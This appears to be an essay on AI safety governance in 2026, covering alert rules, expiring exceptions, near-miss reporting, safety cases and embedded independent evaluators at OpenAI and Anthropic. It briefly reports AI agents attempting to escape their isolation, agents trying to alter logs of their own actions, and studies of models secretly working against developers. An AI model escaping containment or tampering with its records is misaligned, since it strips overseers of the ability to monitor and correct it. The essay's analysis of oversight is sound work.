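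OpenAI also changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after a security alert about its agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under the August rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The burden of proof now falls on whoever wants to continue, as it normally did before a shuttle launch.

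The rule could still erode because dismissing an alert as false is easier than accepting an expensive pause. If 99 alerts in 100 are false, a tired employee who dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time. A company can check for this by having someone from another team reinvestigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

### Exceptions that expire

Many exceptions start for a good reason and continue because nobody ends them. If an exception has an expiry date, the original rule takes effect again unless somebody renews the exception.

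Suppose a team grants two exceptions a month. With no expiry dates, 48 are in force after two years. If each exception expires after three months and managers renew half each time, only about 12 are in force. But if managers renew 95%, about 40 are in force, so the expiry dates make little difference.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center waived the space shuttle's launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row. Each waiver expired after one flight, and Marshall issued a new one for the next. Renewal is a better safeguard when the person deciding can see how many renewals came before and has to give a reason that was not available last time.

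The argument for expiry dates depends more on arithmetic and cases like this than on any trial. They seem well suited to AI, where the system behind an exception can change within weeks. A programmer's standing rule for a coding agent could lapse when a new model replaces the old one. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction internally. Help Net Security reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced standing privileges (permissions that accounts hold all the time) and assessed each paused research job before letting it resume.

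### Reporting what nearly happened

Near-miss reporting can counter both normalization and structural secrecy. A report may reach someone who still finds the event strange, without several layers of managers condensing it first. But Dillon and Tinsley's hurricane experiments suggest that news of a harmless near miss can make readers less careful, so a useful report includes how close the event came to causing harm and what prevented that harm.

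The definition of an incident is especially important for AI agents because safeguards block many attempts that would otherwise succeed. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz) argues that an attempt should count as soon as a model makes it, even if a safeguard blocks it. Suppose agents try to escape 100 times in a month and their isolation stops 99 attempts. A year later, they try 400 times a month and it stops 399. A log of successful escapes would show one in each month, even though attempts had quadrupled.

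The log also has to be protected from the agents. METR found that some had tried to alter records of their own actions, and OpenAI now recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them.

Human reports depend on whether people feel safe making them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right about their fear, people will report fewer problems whatever the reason for the dismissals, and managers could mistake the drop for an improvement.

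### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case could bring much of this information together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it. A safety case helps against drift by making assumptions explicit. If it includes the claim that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, it can also record which model was tested and when. When a new model reveals less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did, a reader can see which evidence no longer applies.

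A safety case that nobody updates will go out of date, as the pacemaker analysis in Leveson's example did. But updating is also risky, because a company can rewrite the argument each time to fit the model it wants to release. Reviewers who compare the new case only with the last one will be judging against a moving baseline, as the team with the silent alarm was.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

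Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the reviewers as the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It adds that the leaders in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to resist schedule pressure. All these leaders work for the company that wants the model, and Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and technical staff.

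OpenAI had put part of this into practice by November. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, and OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. This is evidence that the approvals exist, but it is little evidence of how good the arguments are. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 judgement by the UK's AI Security Institute that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the time. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement if the company carried out all of it, but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

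### Overseers who do not depend on the schedule

An overseer with its own budget is meant to withstand the pressure that weakens the other barriers together. NASA's safety staff lacked that protection and lost posts again in the 1990s. In the earlier example of three barriers under shared pressure, a fourth barrier helped far more if it had a separate budget. An overseer also needs to see the evidence and be able to stop the work, or at least tell people who can.

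Developers used to promise very little outside oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies stated an intention to explore it. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far. The evaluators can inspect and publish, but stopping a training run would still depend on Anthropic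 or on how other people reacted.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend on the company financially. But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

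OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also reports that Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

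Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics share the magazine's concerns. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. In Vaughan's account of NASA, engineers' worries were much clearer in their memos than in the reviews that reached headquarters, which suggests why such access matters. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)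 welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to dismiss its auditors when a product is late, but it does not guarantee a good audit. The FAA had legal authority over Alaska Airlines but too few inspectors to use it properly. Audits of AI companies could also fall short if the work grows faster than the auditors' staff, or if the companies choose and pay the auditors.

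The table separates what the companies and governments had done by December 2026 from what they had only announced. The evidence for OpenAI's internal measures is mainly OpenAI's own description of them.

| Measure | In place | Promised or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases at OpenAI | Approved cases for research jobs in which models act as agents | Cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power |
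| Central stop at OpenAI | Output ends within 35 seconds | An immediate stop |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff with access like an employee's | Publication of METR's assessments |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations for limited studies | The employee-level access that Altman pledged |
| Shared capability limits | OpenAI's scores on one measure | Agreed limits and a way to enforce them |
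| Standards body for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | A plan | A launch by early 2027 |
| Independent audits | A voluntary pledge at the White House | Illinois's requirement from 2028 |

### The case against tight control

All these measures depend on somebody knowing what to hold in place, which is often doubtful with a young technology. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that premature standards may be badly designed, and that companies will learn faster if they publish rough rules early and revise them often. He would rather critics look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it has left open than at how rigorous the first version was.

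A fixed rule can also keep a safeguard in place after it has become less useful. If a regulator had required developers to check models by reading their chain of thought, that rule would have become less useful with Astra and might have discouraged developers from moving to other methods. OpenAI now also uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. A rule that stated how much misbehaviour a monitor must catch would have allowed developers to change methods.

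Rasmussen describes a similar move in American workplace safety. Regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules, and technology changed faster, so they came to rely more on a general duty. This duty requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards but lets them decide how. He also reports the public's worry that such a duty is too loose and hard to enforce. The same worry would apply to a general duty on AI developers, whose rivals and customers may want the loosest reading.

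A company can change its rules every month and still detect drift if it keeps the first version and regularly compares the current rules with it. The 2-point alarm works this way. It allows a new filter or a lower catch rate, but someone has to decide openly whether to accept the loss. Karnofsky's approach needs this comparison more than a slower one would, because many small revisions make drift hard to see.

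The objection that checks turn into paperwork is harder to answer. Paperwork kept the FAA's inspectors away from Alaska Airlines, and it could overwhelm embedded evaluators too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants more of them as the models become more capable.

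Robinson, the safety lead who left OpenAI, thinks new rules are not enough because the problem is the culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He still wants AI companies to have redundant barriers, as nuclear plants and airports do. But his view suggests that a company in a hurry could rush its safety case too.

A company can find out whether a check still works by planting a fault. An auditor might put a test result from an older model into a draft safety case and see whether any senior reviewer objects. If they all sign, the company should repair the review or drop it, because it would miss the same mistake made by accident. Anthropic did much the same when it planted dangerous commands in its approval requests, and it then stopped relying on routine approval by default.
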